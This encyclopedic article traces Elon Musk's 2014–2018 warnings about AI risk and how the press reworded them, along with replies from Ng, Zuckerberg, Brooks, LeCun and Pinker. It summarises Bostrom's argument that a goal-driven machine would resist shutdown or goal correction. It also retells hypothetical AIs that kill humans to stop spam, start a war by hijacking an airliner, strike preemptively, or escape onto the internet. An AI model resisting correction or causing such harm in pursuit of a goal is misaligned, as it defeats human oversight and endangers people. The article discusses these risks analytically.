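# Elon Musk's warnings that AI is "more dangerous than nukes" and a threat to human existence

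## 2014: the "more dangerous than nukes" tweet and the "summoning the demon" remark

In 2014 Elon Musk ran both the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Between August 2014 and March 2018 he warned repeatedly, on Twitter and on stage, that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilization. In the first three months he called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes" and said its developers were "summoning the demon". Both phrases became stock quotations in the public debate about AI, often quoted inaccurately.

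Musk was not an AI researcher, but in June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, Vicarious and DeepMind. He said he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than make a return, because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". IBTimes UK quoted the interview in *Elon Musk*. Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up also backed by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, hoped to write a single program with human-level vision, language and motor control. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought for $400 million earlier that year, after Musk invested.

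An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A superintelligence, which Musk calls "digital superintelligence", is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, did much to popularize both terms. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014.

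Bostrom begins his argument with gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate depends on people because people have better brains. A machine with better brains than ours would put us in the gorillas' position, and its intelligence would not make it kind. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, by Pasick, quotes a passage in which Bostrom argues that engineers could build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and that this is probably easier than building one that values human welfare. Almost any such goal gives the machine reasons to gather resources, improve itself and stop anyone from switching it off or rewriting the goal, because either would keep it from achieving the goal. People may therefore be unable to correct a mistake in the goal once the machine is running. But humans have one advantage, according to a summary of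 the book by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed: "we get to make the first move".

### The tweets of August 2014

Musk recommended the book in a tweet on the first weekend of August 2014: "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." Copies of the tweet on news sites are dated 3 August. Live Science, in *Elon Musk* (2014), gives 2 August, and Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* (2014) places it on Saturday the 2nd, after a tweet praising the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Saturday evening in the United States was already Sunday further east.

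In a second tweet, Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable." A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at start-up and then has no further job. Musk was forecasting, though without a date, that humanity's role may be to start up its own successor. That arguably makes this tweet darker than the first, which made a hedged comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

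Several headlines soon dropped Musk's "potentially". RT, in *Elon Musk* (2014), wrote that AI "will be" more dangerous than nukes, and The Independent, in *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, wrote that it already is. Raw Story (2014) combined the two tweets in its headline, applying "increasingly probable", which Musk had written about the boot loader, to the claim that AI will be more dangerous than nukes. All three outlets quoted Musk accurately below the headline. Pasick's headline kept the hedge, with "could be", but changed AI to robots, which neither tweet mentions. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Elon Musk*, kept "potentially". Bostrom's institute used Musk's tweet as a blurb for the book but left out the comparison to nuclear weapons.

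In March 2015, Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, repeated Musk's line about nukes to him on stage at a conference held by the chipmaker. In the version that SlashGear printed in *"We Don't Have To Worry About Autonomous Cars," So Says Elon Musk* (2015), Huang left out the word "potentially". Musk evidently thought the word mattered; Just Auto reported that he "stressed the word potentially". He then distinguished the AI he feared from self-driving software, which he called "a narrow form of AI", meaning AI built for one kind of task. In March 2018, he dropped the qualifier himself and told an audience in Texas that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes".

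### "Summoning the demon"

On 24 October 2014, Musk spoke on stage for more than an hour at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at the end of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics' three-day centenary celebration. He talked mostly about rockets and Mars. The exchange about AI came 67 minutes into the video, and the Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* has the fullest transcript. An audience member asked whether Musk had any plans to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was anywhere near ready for use.

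Musk did not answer the question about his plans and instead urged care. "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is," he said, "it's probably that." He was "increasingly inclined to think" that governments should provide "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", so that "we don't do something very foolish". He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and reminded the audience of the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. "Doesn't work out," he concluded. Asked whether this meant there would be no HAL 9000 on the trip to Mars, a reference to the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Musk answered that HAL would be easy, "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind. Live Science's reporter noticed that he was still so absorbed in the subject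 that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

The man in Musk's story fails because he trusts safeguards that do not hold. This is Bostrom's control problem, and it does not require a malicious machine, though the image of a demon invites people to picture one. Musk gave a plainer example in the same months. At a *Vanity Fair* conference, as Business Insider recounted in *ELON MUSK*, he imagined a program designed to get rid of e-mail spam that works out that the best method is to get rid of humans. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, had already told almost the same story about an anti-virus filter. Both programs act without hatred and do what their makers asked for, but with far more power than their makers expected.

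Reports repeated Musk's remark about the demon more consistently than his call for oversight. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, printed his answer with the call intact, as did Live Science. But in the press report that the Oxford Martin School reposted as *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, the quotation runs straight from the existential threat to the demon, with no sign that Musk had said anything in between. The cut removes the only part of the answer on which a government could have acted. It also makes his later campaign for regulation look new, when he had tentatively raised the idea in the same answer. His hedges, "if I had to guess" and "probably", are missing from Live Science's headline and opening paragraph, where AI is simply humanity's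 "biggest existential threat".

Transcribers also disagree over small words that don't change the sense. Some heard "If I were to guess", and the ending also appears as "It doesn't work out" and "Didn't work out". International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* has "summoning a demon" and turns the metaphor into a simile, which weakens it slightly. The same article misidentifies the interviewer as MIT's president, Rafael Reif, an understandable mistake, since Reif addressed the symposium that day. The interviewer was the head of the department, Jaime Peraire, whom MIT News, in *AeroAstro turns 100*, names in the text and shows beside Musk in a photograph. SpacePolicyOnline's notice of the event, *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*, also names him, but misspells his name. MIT News left Musk's answer about AI out of its account.

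### The deleted forecast

In November 2014, a comment under Musk's name appeared on Edge.org, a discussion site for scientists and writers, below a piece on AI by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. It soon disappeared, but a Reddit user had saved a screenshot. Musk wrote that AI, excluding narrow AI, was advancing "incredibly fast", and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". He added that the leading companies recognized the danger and believed they could keep bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet", but he was not convinced they could.

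Some readers doubted that Musk had written it. In a LessWrong forum thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one commenter guessed that a crank had impersonated him, partly because "10 years at most" seemed too overconfident for Musk. IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* that Musk's spokespeople had confirmed he wrote it and explained that he had meant it as an e-mail to John Brockman, the founder of Edge, not for publication. Copies of the text vary. The one in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" where others have "artificial intelligence", and includes a sentence in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology". The meaning is the same, since every copy excludes narrow AI. Business Insider ran a headline predicting killer robots within five years, although Musk had not mentioned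 robots and had allowed up to ten years.

This was the only statement of the period with a date attached, so it was the only one that events could plainly contradict. The five years ended in November 2019 and the ten in November 2024, without any superintelligence escaping into the internet. "Something seriously dangerous" is a loose phrase, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that mass job losses, or bots that pass for people online, would fulfil the prediction. That defence is fairly weak, because narrow AI could cause those harms, and Musk had excluded narrow AI in his first sentence.

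### Allies and money

In early January 2015 Musk attended a conference on the future of AI run by the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose president was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and signed the open letter that came out of it. The letter called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" "important and timely". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists among the early signatories Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the president of the main association of AI researchers; and all three founders of DeepMind. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

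Signing the open letter committed a researcher to little more than the view that AI safety deserved study, so a signature does not show that the signer agreed with Musk's "demon" remark. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk and researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who felt that one-sided press coverage was smearing their field. The letter emphasizes AI's potential benefits, including the end of disease and poverty, as well as its pitfalls.

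Musk still drew on the letter's authority when he gave the institute $10 million a few days later. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement (reproduced in Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for work in economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). By July the institute had chosen 37 projects, with extra funds from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. They included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*). A joint grant of about £1 million went to CSER and to the Future of Humanity Institute, headed by Nick Bostrom, whose book Musk had recommended in his tweet eleven months earlier (University of Oxford, 2015, *Elon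 Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*).

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sided with Musk at the end of January, in reply to a Reddit user who asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates expected machines first to do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", he expected them to be intelligent enough to worry about. "I agree with Elon Musk and some others on this," he wrote in the reply, which Quartz printed in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. His timetable was several times longer than the one Musk had sent to Brockman.

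### Early objections, and OpenAI

The best-known rebuttal was also about timing. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to prevent AI from turning evil to trying to combat overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. The shorter version people usually quote comes from a March 2016 conference in San Francisco, where Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard Ng say, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

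To explain why he thought human-level AI was so far off, Ng pointed out that translation programs had read more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people. He concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. Machine translation has improved enormously since, so the gap in quality no longer supports his argument, though people still learn a language from far less text. Ng's talk of software that might "turn evil" also missed Bostrom's argument, which requires only that the software be capable and have the wrong goal. The real disagreement was over whether there was useful work to do in 2015. Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem productively. The signatories of the January letter, many of whom also built AI for a living, had just stated that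 there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

Meanwhile Musk was preparing to enter the field himself. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 11 December 2015, a little under fourteen months after a questioner at MIT had asked about Musk's plans, the two men became co-chairs of OpenAI, a non-profit research company. OpenAI (2015) announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders planned to publish their research and share any patents. In the original press release, which Conn (2015) copied in *OpenAI Announced*,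 they wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's website.

Ten days after the launch, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster technological progress, named "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse as one of ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, which is named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms. ITIF (2015) gave Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking as examples. The group won in January 2016 with 27 percent of a public vote. ITIF (2016) gave the award to a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries", so accounts in which Musk personally won it are slightly inaccurate. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research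 as Musk did. He objected to remarks like "summoning the demon" because, he argued, they frighten the public and policymakers, who then stop funding research.

Musk added to AI funding in 2015, giving $10 million to research and helping to launch a laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. That money was private, however, and Atkinson was also worried about public funding. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, an article in ACM Ubiquity, called the awards "dumb" and noted that the previous year's winners were the American states that had banned Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers.

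## 2017: the warning to US governors, the dispute with Mark Zuckerberg and the tweets about Putin

On 15 July 2017, Musk took his warning to US state governors, who could turn it into law. More than 30 of them were in Providence, Rhode Island, for the National Governors Association's summer meeting, and Brian Sandoval of Nevada interviewed Musk on stage at the closing session. The session launched Sandoval's innovation initiative, "Ahead of the Curve", according to the association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017). Musk talked mostly about cars, solar power and rockets, and spent a small part of the hour on AI.

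Musk wanted more regulation of AI, and soon, though he seemed wary of regulation in general. He told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes back and kills them, and recalled early laws that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every automobile. He also met privately with at least three governors. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that each meeting touched on state rules against selling cars directly to customers, which were hurting Tesla.

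### The argument for regulating early

Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk began with the threat to human survival. He said he had "exposure to the very, most cutting edge AI" and that people should be "really concerned about it", but that the danger would seem "ethereal" to them until they saw robots killing people in the street. The Singju Post has a transcript of the whole session, and e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* has a second transcript of this answer.

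He then said governments should not wait for a disaster before regulating AI. Normally, bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years a government sets up a regulatory agency. Society survived that delay with car accidents, airplane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food because they harmed some people but not society as a whole. AI, he argued, could end civilization, leaving nobody to apply the lesson. He therefore called AI "a rare case" in which regulation had to be "proactive" rather than "reactive".

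Musk's other reason was competition. He argued that a company that held back while its rival built AI would be crushed, so every company would build as fast as it could, even if all would prefer to go slower. No company could stop alone, because its shareholders would ask why it was falling behind. Musk wanted regulators to make "all the teams in the game" pause, and to let them continue only once the regulators were convinced it was safe.

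The point about competition is the stronger of the two, because it holds for any precaution that takes time, whether or not AI threatens civilization. The case for acting before any disaster assumes that the first disaster could be the last, and Musk gave the governors little support for this. He mentioned AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go when some people thought that was 20 years away, and robots that learned to walk within hours. These examples show rapid progress in narrow AI, but not that a more general AI would be dangerous. His model agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, is also not a very good example of proactive regulation, since regulators learned many aviation safety rules from crashes.

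To show how AI might do harm, Musk told a story about the Malaysian airliner that a missile had brought down near the border of Ukraine and Russia. In the story, someone tells an AI to maximize the value of a share portfolio. The AI buys defense companies, bets against consumer companies and sets out to start a war. It hacks the airline's routing server, sends the plane over a war zone and gives an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk stressed that he did not think this had happened. Vanian (2017) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that Musk had told a similar story in a documentary by Werner Herzog. The airliner story has the same structure as Musk's 2014 story about the spam filter.

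Musk told the governors that the most dangerous thing was "not a physical thing" but "a deep intelligence in the network", which could start a war with fake news and forged e-mails, without any robots. The Nevada Independent nevertheless wrote in its headline that he had warned of "rogue robots". Musk was partly responsible for this, because he had brought up killer robots himself. Rindels's report under that headline, *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*, also dates the interview to Friday.

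Musk eventually turned to jobs. He said robots would do everything better than people, "bar nothing", and that transport, with about 12 percent of jobs, would be among the first industries to go. He admitted he was not sure what to do about this, then called it "really the scariest problem to me". Neither transcript makes clear whether he meant the loss of jobs or AI as a whole.

### How reporters changed the wording

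In both transcripts Musk calls AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and, a few sentences later, "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Rindels leaves out "human", which doesn't change the meaning. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), a radio station's copy of an NPR report, opens with "existential threat" and then quotes the second phrase correctly.

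Musk's claim changed more during the session itself. John Hickenlooper of Colorado read back from his notes that AI was "the" fundamental existential risk facing civilization, and asked if that was close enough. Musk replied that in his opinion it was "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization". This is a much stronger claim than calling AI a fundamental risk, because it ranks AI above every other risk, including nuclear war. The press picked up this stronger version. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) changed "biggest" to "greatest" and left out "in my opinion", and later articles in Fortune, which published it, repeated "greatest". Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* kept both "biggest" and "in my opinion".

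Morris also has Musk claiming "access" to the most advanced AI, but both transcripts have "exposure", the word Musk had used in his deleted 2014 comment about DeepMind. "Access" suggests privileged use of secret systems, while "exposure" suggests only that he had seen them.

### "What type of regulations, beyond slow down"

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations. He told Musk he was surprised by the suggestion to regulate "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that if someone announced they had invented a colorless, odorless, explosive gas, people would demand a ban, and there would be no natural gas. He still did not understand "what type of regulations, beyond slow down" Musk had in mind.

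Musk answered that the "first order of business would be to gain insight". He said the government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency, which would find out what AI companies were doing and then write rules to protect the public. This answers Ducey's first point fairly well, since regulators would understand the industry before regulating it. It doesn't answer his second, because Musk named no rule for AI in general. A few minutes earlier, he had made a proposal about hacked cars that was specific enough for a legislator to put in a bill. He wanted every self-driving car to have a button that no software could override, which would give the passenger control and cut the link to the company's servers.

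In his answer, Musk also prejudged the inquiry he was asking for, saying, "Once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid, as they should be."

Musk expected AI companies, though not his own, to complain that regulation would drive the industry to China. He dismissed this by noting that Boeing still builds its aircraft in America. That is a reasonable reply to the fear that companies will move, but it does not address companies already in China, which an American regulator cannot slow down.

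Hickenlooper was far more receptive than Ducey. In an interview for NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the governor compared being in a room with Musk to being with Thomas Edison. He also made a practical argument for regulating early, which was that once an industry has grown up, any new rule "means taking away something from somebody who's already got it". That argument holds even if AI doesn't threaten civilization. The dangers Hickenlooper went on to describe, such as attacks that cut off a city's electricity or water, were also much more familiar than the one Musk had raised.

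### Objections from AI and robotics researchers

Two days after the session, the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks responded at an event at MIT, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." Brooks had a point, since Tesla's software was already on public roads and a regulator could test it. But Musk had told the governors that he accepted regulation of cars, so he could have agreed with Brooks without retracting anything he had said about AI.

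Brooks also argued that the people who issue such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", and that people who do work in the field know how hard it is to make anything work as a product. This was roughly fair to Musk, although he co-chaired OpenAI, but it was wrong as a generalization because Stuart Russell and DeepMind's founders had signed the 2015 letter on AI safety. According to Axios, Brooks and two robotics executives at the event suggested that AI was still at an embryonic stage. That does not rebut Musk's case for proactive regulation, which means making rules while a technology is still immature. One of the executives, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics, simply asserted the opposite of Musk's claim, saying "We will always be in charge of our technology."

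Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, objected to the idea that a machine would want power at all. He told NPR that the "desire to dominate socially is not correlated with intelligence" but with testosterone, which AI systems will not have. His objection applies to films in which robots hate their makers, but not to the airliner story, in which a machine with no wish to dominate anyone starts a war because war is profitable.

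### Zuckerberg and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014, with two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. According to Pulse's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the feud over killer robots*, a reprint from the New York Times, they tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, but he would not change his mind.

The disagreement became public on Sunday, 23 July 2017, eight days after the governors' session. Zuckerberg was smoking meat in his back garden and answering questions on a live video when a viewer asked about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic" and did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". "It's really negative," he said, "and in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible." He did not name Musk in his reply, although the viewer had,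 and Lui (2017) named Musk in the headline *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*.

The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017) quotes at length Zuckerberg's reasons for disagreeing with Musk. He said AI would drive cars more safely than people do and was already helping doctors diagnose illness and match patients with drugs. He argued that people who wanted to slow AI down were therefore opposing safer cars and better diagnosis. He did not see "how in good conscience some people can do that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017). He granted that any technology can do harm and that its builders must be careful.

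Musk replied on Twitter on Tuesday, 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He gave no argument, but promised a "movie on the subject" soon. That evening Zuckerberg posted again about the benefits of AI, mentioning a Facebook paper that had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited. But an award for work on image recognition is not evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe, which was Musk's concern.

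The two men were partly talking about different things. Zuckerberg was describing the near-term benefits of narrow AI, while Musk was describing the danger of superintelligence later on, so both could be right. Musk was building self-driving cars himself, and had told the governors that almost all new cars would be autonomous within ten years. Zuckerberg offered no reason to think that a superintelligence would be safe.

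Musk and Zuckerberg did disagree about slowing down. Musk had asked regulators to make companies pause, and had not exempted cars or medicine. Zuckerberg was right that a pause on all AI would delay inventions that save lives. Limiting the pause to the most general systems would remove most of his objection, but someone would have to define which systems those were, and neither man tried to.

Musk softened his position on 2 August, during a call about Tesla's earnings. Korosec (2017) printed the remarks in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Musk said that government needed "at least insight" and that "insight is different from oversight". He saw "great benefits" in AI and said he was not asking anyone to stop developing it, an idea he blamed on "straw man, hyperbole things that have been written". He had never asked for a stop, but he had asked for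 a pause, and had said of companies that could not yet satisfy the regulators, "otherwise, slow down". Zuckerberg's complaint about people who want to slow AI therefore did not misrepresent him.

### Putin's lesson

Nine days after the call, while North Korea was threatening to fire missiles at Guam, Musk tweeted that anyone not concerned about AI safety should be, because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". He attached a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win" (Segarra, 2017, *Elon Musk: AI Poses ‘Vastly More Risk Than North Korea’*). Three weeks later, a remark by Vladimir Putin led Musk to link the danger from AI to the danger of war.

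On Friday, 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin gave a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl. Organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening remarks in English. They are about choosing a career and do not mention AI. Putin told the pupils that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty and that international competition was "always strong", though he was talking about competitors, not enemies.

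Putin's words about AI come from news reports, and translations differ slightly. In the best-known translation, from the state-funded broadcaster RT, he called AI the future "for all humankind", with "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then made the famous statement that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) has "the one who becomes the leader" and "will be the ruler", which mean the same thing.

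Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a "monopolist position". In GantNews's translation, he did not want AI in any one "pair of hands", and promised that if Russia led the field it would share its technology with the world, "like we are doing now with atomic and nuclear technology". He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had lost would have "no other choice but to surrender" (AAP, *Putin*, 2017).

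Some news outlets reported Putin's remarks as a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, dismissed these outlets as "more excitable". Putin had predicted what would happen if any country came first, and had said that no country should have a monopoly. Still, by telling a national audience that the winner would rule the world, in a lesson about keeping up with competitors, he was plainly encouraging them to compete.

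### Musk's tweets about World War III

On Monday, 4 September, the day after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, Musk tweeted a link to an article in the technology magazine The Verge about the lesson, with the comment "It begins …" In his next tweet he listed "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science" and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." Mediaite's *Elon Musk Thinks ‘Competition for AI Superiority’ Is ‘Most Likely’ Cause* (2017) reproduced the tweets in order.

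The war "may be initiated not by the country leaders, but one of the AI's", Musk wrote in a third tweet, "if it decides that a prepemptive [sic] strike is most probable path to victory" (The Irish News, 2017). In replies to other users, he said that North Korea "should be low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk" because it had "no entangling alliances" that could draw the rest of the world into a war. He also thought that a first strike would be suicide for the North Korean government.

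The second and third tweets describe different causes of war. In the second, people start the war because their countries are competing for the lead in AI. If a government believes what Putin told the schoolchildren, that the leader in AI will rule the world, and its country is falling behind, it has a reason to attack before its rival wins. This could happen even if no superintelligence exists. In the third, a state has given a machine the goal of victory and enough control over weapons to pursue it, and the machine calculates that striking first gives the best odds. Unlike the machine in the airliner story, this one does not have to trick people into war, because it can attack by itself.

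Musk had blamed competition for AI, but some headlines gave AI itself as the cause. The Next Web's *Elon Musk says AI ‘most likely cause’ of World War III* (2017) did this while quoting his own words. SiliconANGLE's *Now, Elon Musk is predicting artificial intelligence will start World War III* (2017) also changed his "may" to "will" and dropped his "imo" ("in my opinion"). The Week's *Elon Musk thinks an AI arms race will cause World War III* correctly gave a race as the cause, but it also used "will".

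These articles also paired Putin's sentence with Musk's forecast, and within days readers from California to Russia could find the two side by side. The Moscow Times presented Musk as "responding to" Putin. The pairing makes the two men seem to be in conversation, with Putin announcing a race for world domination and Musk predicting how it will end. Musk had encouraged this reading by writing "It begins" above the link. Mediaite and The Week both ended the Putin quotation at "ruler of the world", leaving out his words against monopoly. The Next Web mentioned Putin's promise to share, but only after saying he had portrayed AI as the clearest path to world domination.

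Musk's forecast also exposed a weakness in the proposal he had made to the governors in July. He had wanted a regulator to slow every team at once, but no regulator can do that across China, Russia and the United States. The Week noted that he supported a campaign for a United Nations ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. If countries obeyed such a ban, it would be harder for a machine to start a war, but they could still race to develop AI.

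## March 2018: "far more dangerous than nukes", and whether the comparison holds

On 11 March 2018 Musk made a surprise appearance at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. Jonathan Nolan, a creator of *Westworld*, a television series about people who abuse conscious robots, interviewed him. Audience members sent in questions online and voted for their favorites. This produced "a lot of softball questions" because there were so many Musk fans in the hall, according to Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018). Musk talked mostly about Mars, rockets and 2008, when SpaceX and Tesla both nearly failed.

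Musk began his remarks on AI by criticizing those who disagreed with him. In Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), an edited version of the session, he says that "so-called experts" think they know more than they do. He says they define themselves by their intelligence and dismiss the idea that a machine could be far smarter because they dislike it, which he calls "wishful thinking". This might explain why some experts were wrong, but it is not evidence that they were, and it doesn't account for the experts who agreed with him.

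Musk said he was very close to the cutting edge of AI and that "it scares the hell out of me". He cited AlphaGo as evidence of how fast AI was improving. He said that within six to nine months the program went from losing to reasonably good players to beating the European champion, then the former world champion Lee Sedol, then everyone. A successor that had learned by playing against itself then beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Musk called it AlphaZero, but Inverse correctly calls it AlphaGo Zero; AlphaZero was a later program that also played chess. The SXSW festival's own account adds that AlphaGo Zero needed only 70 hours to reach a superhuman level. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice against itself millions of times without interacting with the outside world. Few other tasks allow that, so progress in Go is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

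He then called the arrival of digital superintelligence "the single biggest existential crisis that we face and the most pressing one". He wanted a public body with "insight and oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely, whereas seven months earlier he had told Tesla's investors that government needed "at least insight". He said the danger of AI was "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads" and pointed out that no country lets just anyone build a warhead, which he said "would be insane". "Mark my words AI is far more dangerous than nukes," he said, and asked why AI had no oversight.

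Musk was comparing nukes to superintelligence. He expected narrow AI to lead to job losses and better weapons, but "narrow AI is not a species-level risk," he said in a passage that Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’* includes and Spaceship omits. Readers who see only the line about nukes can easily think it also applies to narrow AI, such as the software in Musk's own cars.

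By March 2018, Musk had dropped the "potentially" of his 2014 tweet. In a 2015 interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, he was still hedging, calling superintelligence "maybe something more dangerous than nuclear weapons" (StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*). Most reports of the Austin session quote him as saying "far more dangerous", but Daily Kos' *Elon Musk at SWSX On Mars Rockets AI Energy* has "much more", perhaps because he had said "much greater" a moment before. The Irish Times printed a loose paraphrase inside quotation marks, in which Musk says that people in general "are smarter than we think they are". In Spaceship's transcript, he starts to say something like that, then corrects himself to say the opposite.

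### Steven Pinker and the self-driving car

Two weeks earlier Musk had quarrelled with Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, about narrow and general AI. Pinker had just published *Enlightenment Now*, which argues that life has been improving for most people and that several predicted catastrophes are unlikely. On a *Wired* podcast he compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He also accused Musk of hypocrisy for warning about AI while being "the world's most energetic purveyor of it" (Schilling, 2018, *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*). If Musk were serious, Pinker said, he would "stop building those self-driving cars". Pinker noted that Musk did not worry about his cars leaving the road to mow people down (Morris, 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s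 Steven Pinker*).

Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that "humanity is in deep trouble" if "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI. General AI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Musk said it "literally" has a million times more computing power than narrow AI and "an open-ended utility function". A utility function is the measure of success that a program tries to maximize.

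Musk was right that a car's software is not a test of his warning, but he gave poor reasons. Nobody had built a general AI in 2018, so nobody could have measured its computing power. The danger also doesn't depend on an open-ended goal. Bostrom's imaginary machine that calculates the decimals of pi has a very narrow goal. It is dangerous because it can pursue that goal by almost any means, whereas a self-driving car can only steer, accelerate and brake.

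Pinker made a better case in print, in *We're told to fear robots*, a book extract published by Popular Science. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. Like Facebook's Yann LeCun, he thought that a machine need not share the human taste for dominating rivals. Bostrom would agree, and would add that intelligence doesn't make a machine care about people either. Pinker's answer is that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would not flood a town merely because someone had told it to keep up the water level behind a dam. Working out what a speaker means, he argued, is part of intelligence. But this conflicts with his first point, which implies that a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still not want to do it.

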